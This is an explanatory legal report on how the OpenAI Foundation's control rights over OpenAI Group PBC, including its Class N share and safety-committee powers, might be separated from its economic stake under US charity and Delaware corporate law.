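# US charity law and separating the OpenAI Foundation's votes from its shares

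## What the Foundation holds and what a split would move

The OpenAI Foundation is an American charity that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that makes ChatGPT, and owns roughly a quarter of it. The Foundation, whose legal name is OpenAI, Inc., appoints the company's directors and can veto some of its most important acts. It plans to fund its grants from its shares, so the more the company is worth, the more the Foundation can give away. In this report, "the split" means a hypothetical transfer of the Foundation's powers of control to a separate body, "the vote-holder", while the Foundation keeps its shares. OpenAI has announced no such plan, so any account of how a split would work is an inference from the present structure.

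### The legal forms involved

A nonprofit corporation has directors but no owners. It may earn a surplus, but it must spend it on the purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with a state. OpenAI's certificate, dated December 2015, is for "a non-stock corporation" in Delaware (OpenAI, 2017). Because such a corporation has no stockholders to elect its directors, they usually choose their own successors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* describes OpenAI's nonprofit board this way (Fried and Reiter, 2026).

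The Foundation is also a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code, which exempts an organisation from income tax if it works for charitable purposes and keeps its earnings out of private hands. Federal law divides these charities into public charities and private foundations, and applies much stricter rules to private foundations. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why the Foundation still counts as a public charity despite its new name.

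A charity has no stockholders who can sue its directors for misusing its assets, so state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, supervise charities on the public's behalf. Under California law, the state's attorney general also supervises nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) places the Foundation among them. The attorneys general of California, where the Foundation has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, therefore both supervise it.

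Unlike the Foundation, the company has stockholders who hope for a profit. It is also a public benefit corporation, a form that Delaware introduced in 2013 (Donovan, *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*). The directors of such a corporation must weigh stockholders' returns alongside the effects of their decisions on society and a public benefit named in the corporation's certificate. The company's named benefit is the mission it shares with the Foundation, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can outdo people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity.

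A corporation can issue several classes of stock, each with its own rights. A class may pay dividends but carry no vote, or carry many votes but pay very little. Founders of technology companies often use such classes to keep control after they have sold most of their shares.

OpenAI's present structure followed a dispute over who should control the company. In December 2024, OpenAI planned to leave the nonprofit with a financial stake but no control of the business. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) says that OpenAI dropped this plan after she and her California colleague pressed it to. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, on terms that the two officials recorded in the California memorandum and a Delaware Statement of No Objection (together, the 2025 agreements). Like a split, the abandoned plan would have left the charity with money but no special votes. But it would have given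 control to the company's ordinary stockholders, whereas a split would give it to a body with a duty to the mission.

### The Class N share

The Foundation's control rests on Class N common stock, which nobody else holds and which appears to consist of a single share. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026), written by members of a coalition critical of the restructuring, describes one special share in addition to the Foundation's ordinary stock. Donovan reports that the certificate authorises 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock, and the final one would be consistent with a single-share class. The California memorandum refers once to "Class N shares", so this is not certain. If there is only one, the Foundation would in practice have to transfer all of its power over appointments or none of it.

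Accounts also differ on how much of the vote Class N carries. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds the stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, too, the Foundation appoints every director and can replace any of them at any time. Aguilar and Bracy more cautiously describe "almost complete control" over the board's composition. One clause of the memorandum may explain the difference. The company needs the Foundation's approval to create or issue stock that can vote on the election of directors, except when it authorises more Class B common stock or issues Class B in an acquisition or similar deal. That exception would have little point unless Class B shares carried some vote in elections. If they do, Class N presumably carries a majority, so its holder still picks the whole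 board.

Article V of the certificate provides a second way to remove directors, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a group of former staff and legal advocates. Stockholders can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months and cannot choose the replacements. In September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board. On a board of nine, the investors could remove three directors in a year, and the Foundation could then fill the seats with people who held the same views as those removed.

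A set of consent rights comes with the Class N stock. The California Attorney General lists six acts for which the company needs the Foundation's prior written approval:

- amending its corporate governance guidelines;
- amending the article of its certificate that contains the mission;
- selling material assets of the group, or agreeing to a "deemed liquidation event", which in start-up finance normally means a merger or sale that passes control to new owners;
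- issuing more Class N stock;
- creating or issuing other stock with a vote on directors, apart from the Class B exception;
- changing the certificate or bylaws, by merger or otherwise, in a way that does disproportionate harm to the Class N holder's rights.

These powers let the Foundation refuse certain decisions, but not set the company's budget or order a change of product. For that it must rely on the directors it appoints. The powers also do not include a general veto over the sale of new shares to investors, so fundraising can shrink the Foundation's stake in the company without changing its control.

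### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's power over safety and security has a separate legal basis. Under the memorandum, the Foundation and the company were to sign a contract giving the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, "an effective approval right" over what the company does in this area. The committee can demand protective measures, up to stopping the release of a model, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board only as an observer.

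The committee has used these powers. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter recalled that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that its requests for more data had led to other delays. He recalled no pushback from the company. The dates, reasons and lengths of the delays are not public. The contract and the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority are not public either, so outsiders do not know which decisions count as safety and security matters.

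As the memorandum is worded, the authority over safety comes from the contract and from the committee's place within the Foundation. Aguilar and Bracy instead treat it as coming from the Class N share. The difference matters for a split because transferring the share would not by itself transfer the contract.

### The economic stake

The Foundation's money is in ordinary shares and a warrant. When the restructuring closed, OpenAI put the shares at 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By 31 December, its interests in the company were worth $167 billion, according to a tax filing that the *New York Times* obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) describes.

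In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If all of that money bought new shares, existing holders kept 730/852 of their former portion, and the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%. Not For Private Gain uses this calculation to value the stake at about $190 billion. In November the company reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026), which by the same method leaves the Foundation with about 22%. Both percentages are estimates, and any other new shares would lower them.

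| Date | Basis | Ordinary shares | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI's figure at closing | 26% | about $130 billion |
| December 2025 | tax filing | no percentage in the reports | $140.2 billion, plus $26.8 billion in rights to shares |
| March 2026 | $852 billion valuation | about 22.3% | about $190 billion |
| November 2026 | reported $1.25 trillion valuation | about 22% | about $275 billion |

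The "rights to shares" in the tax filing are presumably the warrant, which is a contractual right to receive more stock later. OpenAI explains that the warrant pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years, and that the Foundation receives more stock the further the price exceeds the set level. This fits an ordinary option that the company settles in shares. If the warrant covers *n* shares at a set price *K*, the Foundation would receive *n*(*P* − *K*)/*P* shares when the price at expiry, *P*, is above *K*, and nothing otherwise. At twice the set price, it would receive half of *n*. OpenAI has not disclosed *n*, so outsiders cannot calculate the possible payout. On the estimates above, a share had slightly more than doubled in value by November 2026, far short of the tenfold rise required.

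### What would change hands

The Foundation's votes and its financial stake are already in different securities. To split them, the Foundation would transfer the Class N stock, with whatever consent rights pass with it, and keep its ordinary shares and its warrant. It would not have to sell any ordinary stock. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up Class N, but it must give the California attorney general 21 days' notice of certain changes of control.

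Aguilar and Bracy point out that, conversely, the Foundation could sell all of its equity and still control the board. In a variant called the reverse split, the Foundation would keep the votes and give its economic stake to a separate grantmaking charity.

A split would have to settle separately who holds the committee's contract. If the Foundation kept it, the Foundation would have both the fortune and the power to stop a release, and the split would not cover the decisions that matter most to supporters of the split. If the Foundation tried to pass it on, the company would probably have to agree to a new contract with the vote-holder. Another agreement requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and research it reasonably needs for the mission. A vote-holder would want a similar agreement, since it could hardly supervise an AI developer without that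 kind of access. Several promises in the 2025 agreements last only while the Foundation holds Class N.

Even after a split, the Foundation might keep some votes. Not For Private Gain assumes that the Foundation's ordinary shares count in the stockholders' two-thirds vote to remove directors. At present this protects the Foundation's appointees, because with 26% of the votes on its side, opponents would need about 90% of all the other shares to dismiss one of them. After a split, the Foundation could use the same shares to help remove directors appointed by the new vote-holder. In October 2025 the Foundation and Microsoft together held 53%, less than 14 points short of the two-thirds they would need. A careful split would probably include a promise by the Foundation not to vote its shares in this way.

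A stock market listing could affect the timing. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported in June that OpenAI had confidentially submitted the registration document for a public offering but had not decided on a date. Companies commonly rewrite their certificates before they list, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers will remain.

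### Why anyone would want a split

The people who decide whether to slow the company down also oversee a fortune that grows with its value. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), writing as chair of OpenAI's board, presents this link as an advantage because the company's success raises the value of the Foundation's stake and lets it spend more on philanthropy, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protection against the risks of AI. But on the November estimate, a 1% fall in the company's value would reduce the value of the Foundation's stake by about $2.75 billion on paper. In March 2026, the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. A committee member who wants to hold back a profitable model must accept that the delay may reduce funding for medical research, and might hesitate for that reason rather than out of greed.

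The warrant adds to the pressure, because it expires worthless unless the share price has passed a very high mark by a fixed date. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better, and that it could bias the committee's decisions on releases.

The company's certificate already forbids the reasoning that worries these critics. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must disregard "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". The Foundation is a stockholder, so on a plain reading the directors must also disregard its grant budget. But outsiders can rarely check what a director had in mind, and the rule does not clearly cover other decisions in which money and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. Kolter's two delays are some evidence that the committee will act despite the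 money at stake, but they don't show how it would act if a delay were very expensive.

Another argument for a split, which does not depend on anyone's motives, is that giving away billions of dollars and supervising an AI company are different jobs. Not For Private Gain found that by September 2026 the Foundation had hired people to make grants, but found no public sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. In court, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If a separate body held the votes and made no grants, oversight would be its only job. Some European foundation-owned companies already work this way. At Bosch, the German engineering group, a charitable foundation owns nearly all of the capital, while a separate trust body casts nearly all of the votes.

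Fried and Reiter give reasons to doubt that supervisors without a financial stake would do better. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. At the time, the nonprofit reportedly held about 2% of the equity, along with a claim on profits above a cap. Some 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned, and all but one of the original directors left. Fried and Reiter see these directors as unaccountable and say they nearly destroyed the company and set back their own cause, though a supporter of the split might take the episode as proof that a board with little money at stake will act on its judgement. OpenAI's investors still cannot remove such guardians altogether, whereas a large majority of investors can at its rival Anthropic. On Fried and Reiter's view, the Foundation's shares are a useful restraint because they give it a reason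 to care what its decisions cost.

A split would also leave in place conflicts of interest unrelated to the Foundation's shares. Nine directors serve on both boards, and Not For Private Gain reports that six of the ten directors have business ties to OpenAI or its market, including the heads of companies that buy OpenAI's products. If the same people joined the vote-holder's board, they would keep those ties.

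## Choosing who receives the votes and how they are transferred

To separate the Foundation's votes from its shares, the board would have to choose a recipient for the votes and a legal instrument for transferring them. These choices determine which obstacles it would face. The attorneys general can still supervise whoever controls the company if the recipient is a charity, but they may lose that power if it is a private business. If the Foundation transfers its votes but keeps the Class N share, it may avoid a problem in the company's certificate while breaking a promise to California.

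### Charities as recipients

The most cautious choice is another public charity, probably a new Delaware nonprofit corporation with the same mission. Its directors could choose their own successors, as the Foundation's do, or its founding documents could let outside bodies such as universities appoint some directors. An attorney general could take the directors to court if they strayed from the mission. Section 501(c)(3) also requires a charity to commit its assets to charitable purposes even if it closes, so the Class N share could not pass into private hands just because the vote-holder dissolved.

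Federal law treats a new charity as a private foundation rather than a public charity unless it fits an exception, such as those for schools, hospitals and charities with broad financial support from the public. A charity that owns one share and has one donor may struggle to qualify for an exception.

It might qualify instead as a supporting organisation, which counts as a public charity because it exists to help other public charities. There are three types. In Type I, the supported charities appoint at least a majority of the organisation's board. In Type II, the same people control the organisation and the charities it supports. A Type III organisation is more independent, but it must stay responsive to the charities it supports and meet stricter tax rules.

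If the vote-holder supported the Foundation, the Foundation would choose most of the vote-holder's board under Type I, and the same people would run both organizations under Type II. Either arrangement would separate the votes from the money formally but not in practice. The separation would work better if the vote-holder supported other charities, such as a group of universities. Those charities would indirectly choose OpenAI's directors, so the Foundation would need to be confident that they wanted this role and had no stake of their own in the company's success.

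A private foundation has the same duty to charity and answers to the same state officials. Its founders usually choose the first board, which then chooses its own successors. Federal tax law limits how much of a business a private foundation may control, so it would be awkward for one to hold a share whose only use is controlling a business.

### Recipients outside charity law

A social welfare organisation, exempt from tax under section 501(c)(4), is also a nonprofit with a board and no owners. Unlike a charity, it can lobby without limit, which might appeal to people who also want the vote-holder to press for AI regulation. Federal law bars it from using its earnings to enrich insiders but does not require it to leave its assets to charity when it closes. State attorneys general have clear authority over property that such an organisation holds for charitable purposes and less certain authority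 over its other property. The Foundation would therefore want to write a charitable restriction into the transfer.

Another option is a purpose trust. An ordinary private trust needs beneficiaries because somebody must be able to sue the trustees for misconduct. Section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code allows a trust for a non-charitable purpose to have no beneficiaries. The trustees govern it, and the trust document can name a person to enforce the purpose. If it names nobody, Delaware's Court of Chancery can appoint someone. A Delaware trust that holds stock can last indefinitely. The owners of the clothing company Patagonia put its voting stock in a purpose trust.

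The assets of such a trust need not stay charitable, and the attorney general has no regular role in supervising it. But a trust's label does not decide whether it is charitable, and if the trust document simply repeated the Foundation's mission, a court might well find the purpose charitable and let the attorney general enforce the trust. To stay outside charity law, the founders would probably have to add a noncharitable aim, which would make the gift harder for the Foundation to justify.

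OpenAI's rival Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that chooses company directors. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024) describes the voting thresholds that the certificate sets for changing the trust's powers. Large enough majorities of stockholders can change those powers without the trustees' consent. To be protected, a vote-holder therefore needs both a well-written trust document and a veto over changes to the company's certificate, like the veto the Foundation has now.

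The votes could also go to an ordinary corporation or limited liability company. Its owners would choose its managers and could normally keep or sell whatever it owned. Making it a public benefit corporation would add little, because the public still could not enforce its purpose. Fried and Reiter note that until such a corporation is listed on a stock market, only stockholders with at least 2% of its shares can sue over how it balances profit against its public benefit. An ordinary company makes sense as a vote-holder only if a charity or a purpose trust owns it, and that owner would then be the real recipient.

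This choice would also revive the main objection to OpenAI's abandoned plan. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the two attorneys general, opposed moving control over artificial general intelligence from a charity to a for-profit enterprise. Transferring the votes to another charity would keep control with a charity, but critics could still ask why the Foundation should give it up.

### The transfer terms of the Class N share

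Stockholders in a Delaware corporation can normally sell or give away their shares, but section 202 of the Delaware General Corporation Law allows the certificate of incorporation, the bylaws or a contract to restrict transfers. *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that OpenAI's certificate contains "compliance-oriented ownership restrictions", but does not explain them or connect them to Class N.

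The California Attorney General's memorandum has no rule on transfers either. It leaves the decision "whether to relinquish" Class N to the Foundation's board, but relinquishing a share could mean transferring it to someone else or giving it up entirely. At many technology companies, a founder's high-vote shares become ordinary shares when the founder transfers them. If Class N worked this way, a transfer would end the Foundation's control without giving it to anyone else. The public summaries by Not For Private Gain and in the article on the company's formation do not cover transfer, conversion or cancellation, but the certificate itself may cover them.

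Fried and Reiter summarize Article IV as giving the Foundation a majority of the voting power in director elections as long as it owns one share of Class N. This supports the view that other stock also carries some vote. Read literally, the summary makes the majority depend on the Foundation's ownership, so another owner might receive the share without the majority. But Fried and Reiter may only have been describing the present holder of a right that any later holder would also have.

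The memorandum has wording that supports each reading. The Foundation holds the approval rights over the company's decisions as long as it holds Class N stock, which could make those rights personal to the Foundation. But one of them protects "the holder of Class N Common Stock, in its capacity as a holder", which would fit any owner.

It is similarly unclear whether the Foundation's ordinary shares count in a vote to remove directors. Not For Private Gain counts them, but Fried and Reiter read the certificate as requiring two-thirds of the voting power of the shares that the Foundation does *not* hold. If they are right and the clause excludes the Foundation by name, its ordinary shares would still not count after a split, and it could not use them to remove the vote-holder's directors. If the clause instead excludes whoever holds Class N, the Foundation's shares would count once the split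 took effect.

The company could settle these doubts by amending its certificate to give the rights expressly to the vote-holder. Its board would have to propose the change, and stockholders with a majority of the relevant votes would have to approve it. The Foundation would probably have to consent too. Investors in start-ups often have a veto over some amendments through their preferred stock, a class with priority over common stock. OpenAI's certificate authorises about 5.5 billion preferred shares, and if those carry such a veto, investors could demand something in return for their agreement.

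According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the company did not amend its certificate between the restructuring and September 2026. The planned stock market listing may make the terms easier to find, because a public prospectus would have to explain how Class N limits the rights of the shares on offer.

### Moving the share itself

In an outright transfer, the Foundation's board approves the gift or sale, the Foundation signs over the share, and the company records the vote-holder as the new owner in its stock ledger, the list that determines who can vote. Legal title passes to the vote-holder, and the Foundation cannot reverse the transfer unless the agreement lets it take the share back, for example if the vote-holder abandons the mission. Such a right is a useful safeguard, but the Foundation could also use it to pressure a vote-holder whose caution was costing the Foundation money.

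The company could instead cancel the Foundation's share and issue a new one to the vote-holder. This might help if the certificate forbids transfers of Class N but allows the company to issue it to someone else. The Foundation can veto new Class N stock only while it holds some, so it would lose that veto if it gave up its share first. Nobody would then hold the special votes until the new share was issued, and holders of the other voting stock might elect the board in the meantime. The parties would need to approve both steps in advance and complete them at the same time.

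Cancellation also involves the company's directors more deeply. In an outright transfer, the Foundation disposes of its own property, and the company's role is mostly to record the change. To issue a new share, the company's board must decide to give control to an outsider, probably for a nominal price, and investors could argue that the directors had failed in their duties to the company. Cancellation would not solve the problem in Article IV either. If the majority belongs to the Foundation by name, the certificate would have to be amended for a new share just as it would for an old one.

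A listing would complicate this, because the main American stock exchanges restrict moves that reduce the votes of existing public stockholders, such as issuing new high-vote stock. OpenAI could argue that replacing one Class N share with another takes nothing from anybody, but it would be simpler to replace the shares before the listing.

Both methods would probably require notice to the attorneys general. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before a change of control or an amendment that takes away its sole right to appoint directors. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* lists a similar promise to Delaware, covering "significant changes in corporate governance".

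### Moving only the vote

Delaware law allows a stockholder to separate the vote from a share's other rights. One way is a voting trust, which even a single stockholder can set up under section 218 of the General Corporation Law. The Foundation would sign an agreement with a trustee, deliver a copy to the company and transfer the Class N share into the trustee's name. The trustee would hold legal title and cast the votes, while the Foundation would remain the beneficial owner, entitled to any other benefits of the share. Other stockholders could inspect the agreement.

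A voting trust can last for any period its agreement sets, after which the Foundation gets its share back. Before then, the Foundation can end the trust only as the agreement allows. But if the Foundation and the trustee could change the terms by themselves, they could end the trust whenever it became inconvenient. To be durable, the trust would have to require someone else's consent to changes, perhaps that of a court or an attorney general. It would also have to direct the trustee to vote for the mission, because a trustee otherwise looks after the beneficial owner, here the Foundation with its $275 billion stake.

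A proxy gives its holder authority to vote someone else's shares without transferring legal title. The owner can normally revoke it at any time. Under section 212(e), a proxy is irrevocable only if it says so, and only for as long as its holder has an interest "sufficient in law" to support it. The usual example is a lender who has taken the shares as security for a loan, but the interest can also be in the corporation generally. In *Haft v. Haft* (1995), the Court of Chancery upheld an irrevocable proxy that Herbert Haft held over his son's shares in the retailer Dart Group, because Haft's position as the company's chief executive was a sufficient interest.

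An independent guardian with no loan, shares or job at OpenAI would have a weaker case. Its wish to see the mission succeed might not count as an interest, because many outsiders could claim the same wish. The Foundation could give the guardian some ordinary shares, but this would restore the financial motive that a split should remove. A contract to provide services to the company might work better, though no court appears to have tested one for this purpose.

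Delaware courts also read irrevocable proxies narrowly. In *Daniel v. Hawkins* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that a proxy did not bind a later buyer of the shares because its wording did not clearly cover later owners. A proxy over the Class N share could likewise fail to bind a successor if the Foundation gave it the share.

The last instrument is a contract in which the Foundation promises to vote as the vote-holder directs. Section 218 expressly allows such contracts between two or more stockholders, so the vote-holder would probably buy at least one ordinary share. The Foundation would keep legal title and cast the votes itself. The weakness is that a court might not make the Foundation keep its promise. In *Ringling Bros. v. Ringling* (1947), two owners of the circus company had agreed to vote together, and one refused. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the agreement but only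 threw out the votes that breached it, and did not order the owner to vote as promised. If a court did the same with Class N, the vote-holder would block the Foundation's candidates but not elect its own. A modern contract could provide for a court order enforcing the promise, or include a proxy that takes effect if the Foundation refuses to comply.

These instruments also cover fewer of the Foundation's powers than they seem to. A proxy covers stockholder votes, whether cast at meetings or by written consent. The Foundation's approval rights, such as its veto over a sale of the company, may not be stockholder votes, so the Foundation would also have to promise to use them as directed by whoever holds the votes.

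A proxy or voting contract would keep the Class N share in the Foundation's name, which would preserve the majority if Article IV ties it to the Foundation's ownership. But the California memorandum commits the Foundation to keeping control for as long as it holds Class N, and an irrevocable proxy would give control away while that commitment was still in force. An outright transfer would end the commitment along with the Foundation's ownership. In a voting trust, the trustee would be the registered owner and the Foundation the beneficial owner, so lawyers could dispute which of them "holds" the share under Article IV or the memorandum.

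A revocable proxy would fit the promise better because the Foundation could always take back control. But the Foundation could withdraw it as soon as the vote-holder made an expensive decision, so it would not really separate the votes from the shares. A board that wanted a lasting arrangement would be wise either to amend the certificate before an outright transfer or to ask California to change the memorandum before granting an irrevocable proxy.

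### The reverse split

The Foundation could avoid most of these difficulties by keeping the votes and moving the money to a new grantmaking charity, a reverse split. The people who can stop a model's release would then no longer manage a fortune whose value depends on the company, which is the main aim of a split.

A reverse split raises fewer legal questions because the Foundation would keep the powers that the 2025 agreements gave it. The split would not depend on whether Class N can be transferred, and the safety contract would not need a new party. Charities also routinely give shares to other charities. A reverse split would be consistent with OpenAI's public promise in May 2025 that it would "remain a nonprofit that oversees and controls the for-profit".

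The Foundation could also give away its ordinary shares in stages, such as a tenth each year, and stop if the new charity performed badly. The Foundation could not recover shares it had already given unless the terms of the gift allowed this.

The Foundation would still need money for its own work. If it kept 1% of its present stake, worth about $2.75 billion on the November estimate, and reinvested the proceeds elsewhere, a 4% return would provide $110 million a year for oversight. It could also rely on the company's agreement to supply staff and technology for free, under which the Foundation's board decides any disagreement about what the Foundation reasonably needs. But an endowment would be safer, because an overseer that borrows all its experts from the company it oversees is not very independent.

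Private companies often restrict sales and gifts of ordinary shares, and the warrant may have its own limits on transfer. If the Foundation had to keep the warrant, it would still have a reason to favour a rapid rise in the share price. The Foundation would have to show that giving away nearly all its wealth served its mission, and the new charity would face tax questions about owning so much of one business.

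The new charity would also have some influence over the company's board. Suppose each ordinary share has one vote on removing directors and the charity receives the Foundation's whole stake of about 22%. If the charity opposed a removal or did not vote, the other holders would need about 85% of their own shares to reach two-thirds of the total. If it supported the removal, they would need only about 57%. A charity whose budget depended on the share price might be tempted to help investors remove a cautious director. The Foundation could guard against this by making the gift on the condition that the charity never votes for a removal.

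The most serious drawback of a reverse split is that it leaves the present directors in charge. The California memorandum required at least one director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not named one by September 2026. The Foundation's senior grantmakers, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, would presumably move to the new charity, leaving behind a board with great powers and very few staff. A new vote-holder could start with different directors and its own experts. The Foundation could make the same changes without a split, but only if its present board chose to.

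The table sets out four versions of the separation. Transfers to a 501(c)(4) organisation or an ordinary company belong with the non-charitable trust, because in each case control may no longer be subject to charity law. A voting contract belongs with the voting trust and the proxy.

| Version | What moves | Legal title to Class N afterwards | Who can enforce the purpose | Can the Foundation undo it? |
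|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to another charity | Class N, by transfer or by cancellation and reissue | The new charity | Attorneys general | Only under a right in the agreement, or if the new charity consents |
| Transfer to a non-charitable trust | Class N, by the same methods | The trustees | A person whom the trust document names or the Court of Chancery appoints | Only under a right in the trust document or transfer agreement |
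| Voting trust or proxy | The right to vote Class N | The trustee in a voting trust; the Foundation under a proxy | The parties to the agreement; attorneys general still supervise the Foundation | At the end of the term; earlier if the agreement allows it or a proxy loses its supporting interest |
| Reverse split | Ordinary shares and, if transferable, the warrant | The Foundation | Attorneys general, for both charities | It can stop further gifts but not normally recover earlier ones |

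## Whether the Foundation's board may give up control

The California memorandum leaves the decision to relinquish Class N to the Foundation's board, but the directors still have duties under Delaware law. If a split breached those duties, a court could undo it even if the lawyers had drafted every document correctly.

### The duties of charity directors

Lawyers usually describe three duties of a charity's directors. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the charity ahead of their own interests and those of any other organisation they serve. The duty of obedience requires them to keep the charity to the purpose in its certificate.

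Business directors owe care and loyalty too, but the duty of obedience rarely restricts them, because most companies' certificates allow any lawful business. A charity's certificate is usually narrower. Delaware judges seldom use the term "obedience". In the leading decision, *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court instead described a "special duty" to advance the charity's goals and protect its assets. An act that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is ultra vires, meaning the corporation has no legal power to do it.

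Short of such a threat, directors have wide discretion. Judges do not second-guess the wisdom of a charity's decisions, or a business's. A court reviewing a split would therefore consider whether the plan endangered the mission and whether the people who approved it had a conflict of interest, not whether it was the best possible plan.

### How the court tested a deal with a conflict of interest

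*Oberly* arose from a quarrel among four siblings who ran the F.M. Kirby Foundation, a Delaware charity their grandfather had endowed. By 1985 the charity owned 15% of Alleghany, a holding company, and those shares made up 80% of its assets. Federal tax law gave it until 1986 to dispose of most of them. Alleghany offered to exchange American Express stock it owned for the shares. Fred Kirby, one of the siblings, was chairman of Alleghany and president of the charity's board. His brother Allan was a director of both, and all four siblings held large blocks of Alleghany stock. The siblings approved the exchange unanimously, and Delaware's attorney general later challenged it.

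The attorney general wanted the court to apply trust law, under which trustees can almost never deal with a trust for their own benefit. The judges instead applied corporate law, reasoning that a founder who sets up a corporation chooses the more flexible rules that come with it. A charitable corporation may therefore make a deal in which its directors have a personal interest if independent directors approve it or a court finds it fair. The Kirby charity had no independent directors, so only a court could approve the exchange. The siblings had to prove that both their dealings and the price were entirely fair.

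They succeeded. The charity's lawyer had bargained with Alleghany's bankers for more than a month. He asked for more than the market price, they offered less, and the two sides settled on the market price. The charity received about 2.06 million American Express shares for about 1.12 million Alleghany shares. It had not looked for other buyers or paid an investment bank for an opinion, but the judges thought the alternatives were plainly worse. A large public sale would have pushed the price down, and a private buyer would have wanted a discount because securities rules restricted resale for two years. The judges measured fairness by what the shares were worth to the charity, so it did not matter that Alleghany saved $26 million in tax.

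This test suits a sale of Class N better than a gift, which has no price to examine. For a gift, a court would probably ask how the mission would fare under the realistic alternatives, such as keeping the votes and adding independent directors to the Foundation's board.

The siblings' quarrel led to a second ruling. Fred had secretly made his wife and children members of the charity, and together they voted his siblings off the board. The court refused to remove him because nobody had proved that he had harmed the charity financially or profited from his conduct. It also found no breach of duty when he voted the charity's shares to elect himself to companies' boards. By the same reasoning, the Foundation's directors may appoint themselves to OpenAI's board as long as this does not harm the Foundation.

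A footnote in the opinion may matter most for separating the votes from the shares. Independent directors' approval of a deal does not bind the charity if the deal poses a clear threat to its purpose or assets. The attorney general would have to prove the threat. The court left open how closely judges should examine such a case.

### Giving assets to another charity

The other main precedent also began with a family feud. After the Independence Foundation's founder, William Donner, died in 1953, its members quarreled over its grants. In 1961 the directors gave about $25 million, or 55% of its assets, to a new charity for one faction to run. Donner's adoptive daughters sued, arguing that charity directors, like trustees, may not hand over control of funds that they have a duty to manage themselves.

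In *Denckla v. Independence Foundation* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court assumed that this was correct as trust law but held that it did not apply. Donner had given his money outright, so the charity's only duty was to use it for the purposes in its certificate. The certificate allowed the directors to spend capital as well as income on human well-being and to support other charitable institutions. The directors could decide how much to give. The court added that the feud had endangered the charity's purposes and that dividing the charity seemed the only way left to carry them out.

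Opponents of a split would probably complain that the directors had abdicated. The trial judge addressed the same complaint in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Denckla v. Independence Foundation* (1962), pointing out that a charity gives up control over the money whenever it makes an unrestricted grant. If a charity gives to the Red Cross, the Red Cross decides how to spend the gift. He thought it might even be desirable for the new charity to have a separate board.

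*Denckla* is a helpful precedent for a split that sends the votes to another charity, but the cases differ. Independence, the charity in *Denckla*, existed to give money away, and its stated purpose covered almost all charitable work. After it gave part of its money to another charity, both could do the same work with the money they held. The Foundation probably cannot divide its control this way, so a split would leave it with none.

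The Foundation's own rules may also be stricter. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) includes bylaws from January 2016 that let the nonprofit make grants for its purposes but require the board to keep "ultimate control" over those grants. If that rule still applies, an irrevocable gift of Class N might conflict with it. The directors could amend the rule first. OpenAI has evidently changed the bylaws before, because the 2016 version capped the board at seven directors and the Foundation now has more.

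### The argument that control is essential

The strongest legal objection to a split comes from critics of OpenAI's abandoned 2024 plan. Applied to a split, their reasoning has four steps:

1. The Foundation's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.
2. Controlling a leading AI developer is its main means of doing so.
3. Grants, however large, cannot replace that control.
4. Giving up control would therefore threaten the purpose, which the directors have no power to do.

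Few people dispute the first step. In its April 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain quoted the nonprofit's purpose from a 2020 amendment to its certificate. The group stressed that this purpose always comes first and that building AGI is only one way to pursue it.

The group relied mainly on OpenAI's own statements for the second step. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it listed control by the nonprofit's board among the "checks and balances" that would protect the mission. In 2023 Altman told Congress that the structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission and named nonprofit control as the first safeguard. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles, states that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to influence how AGI affects society.

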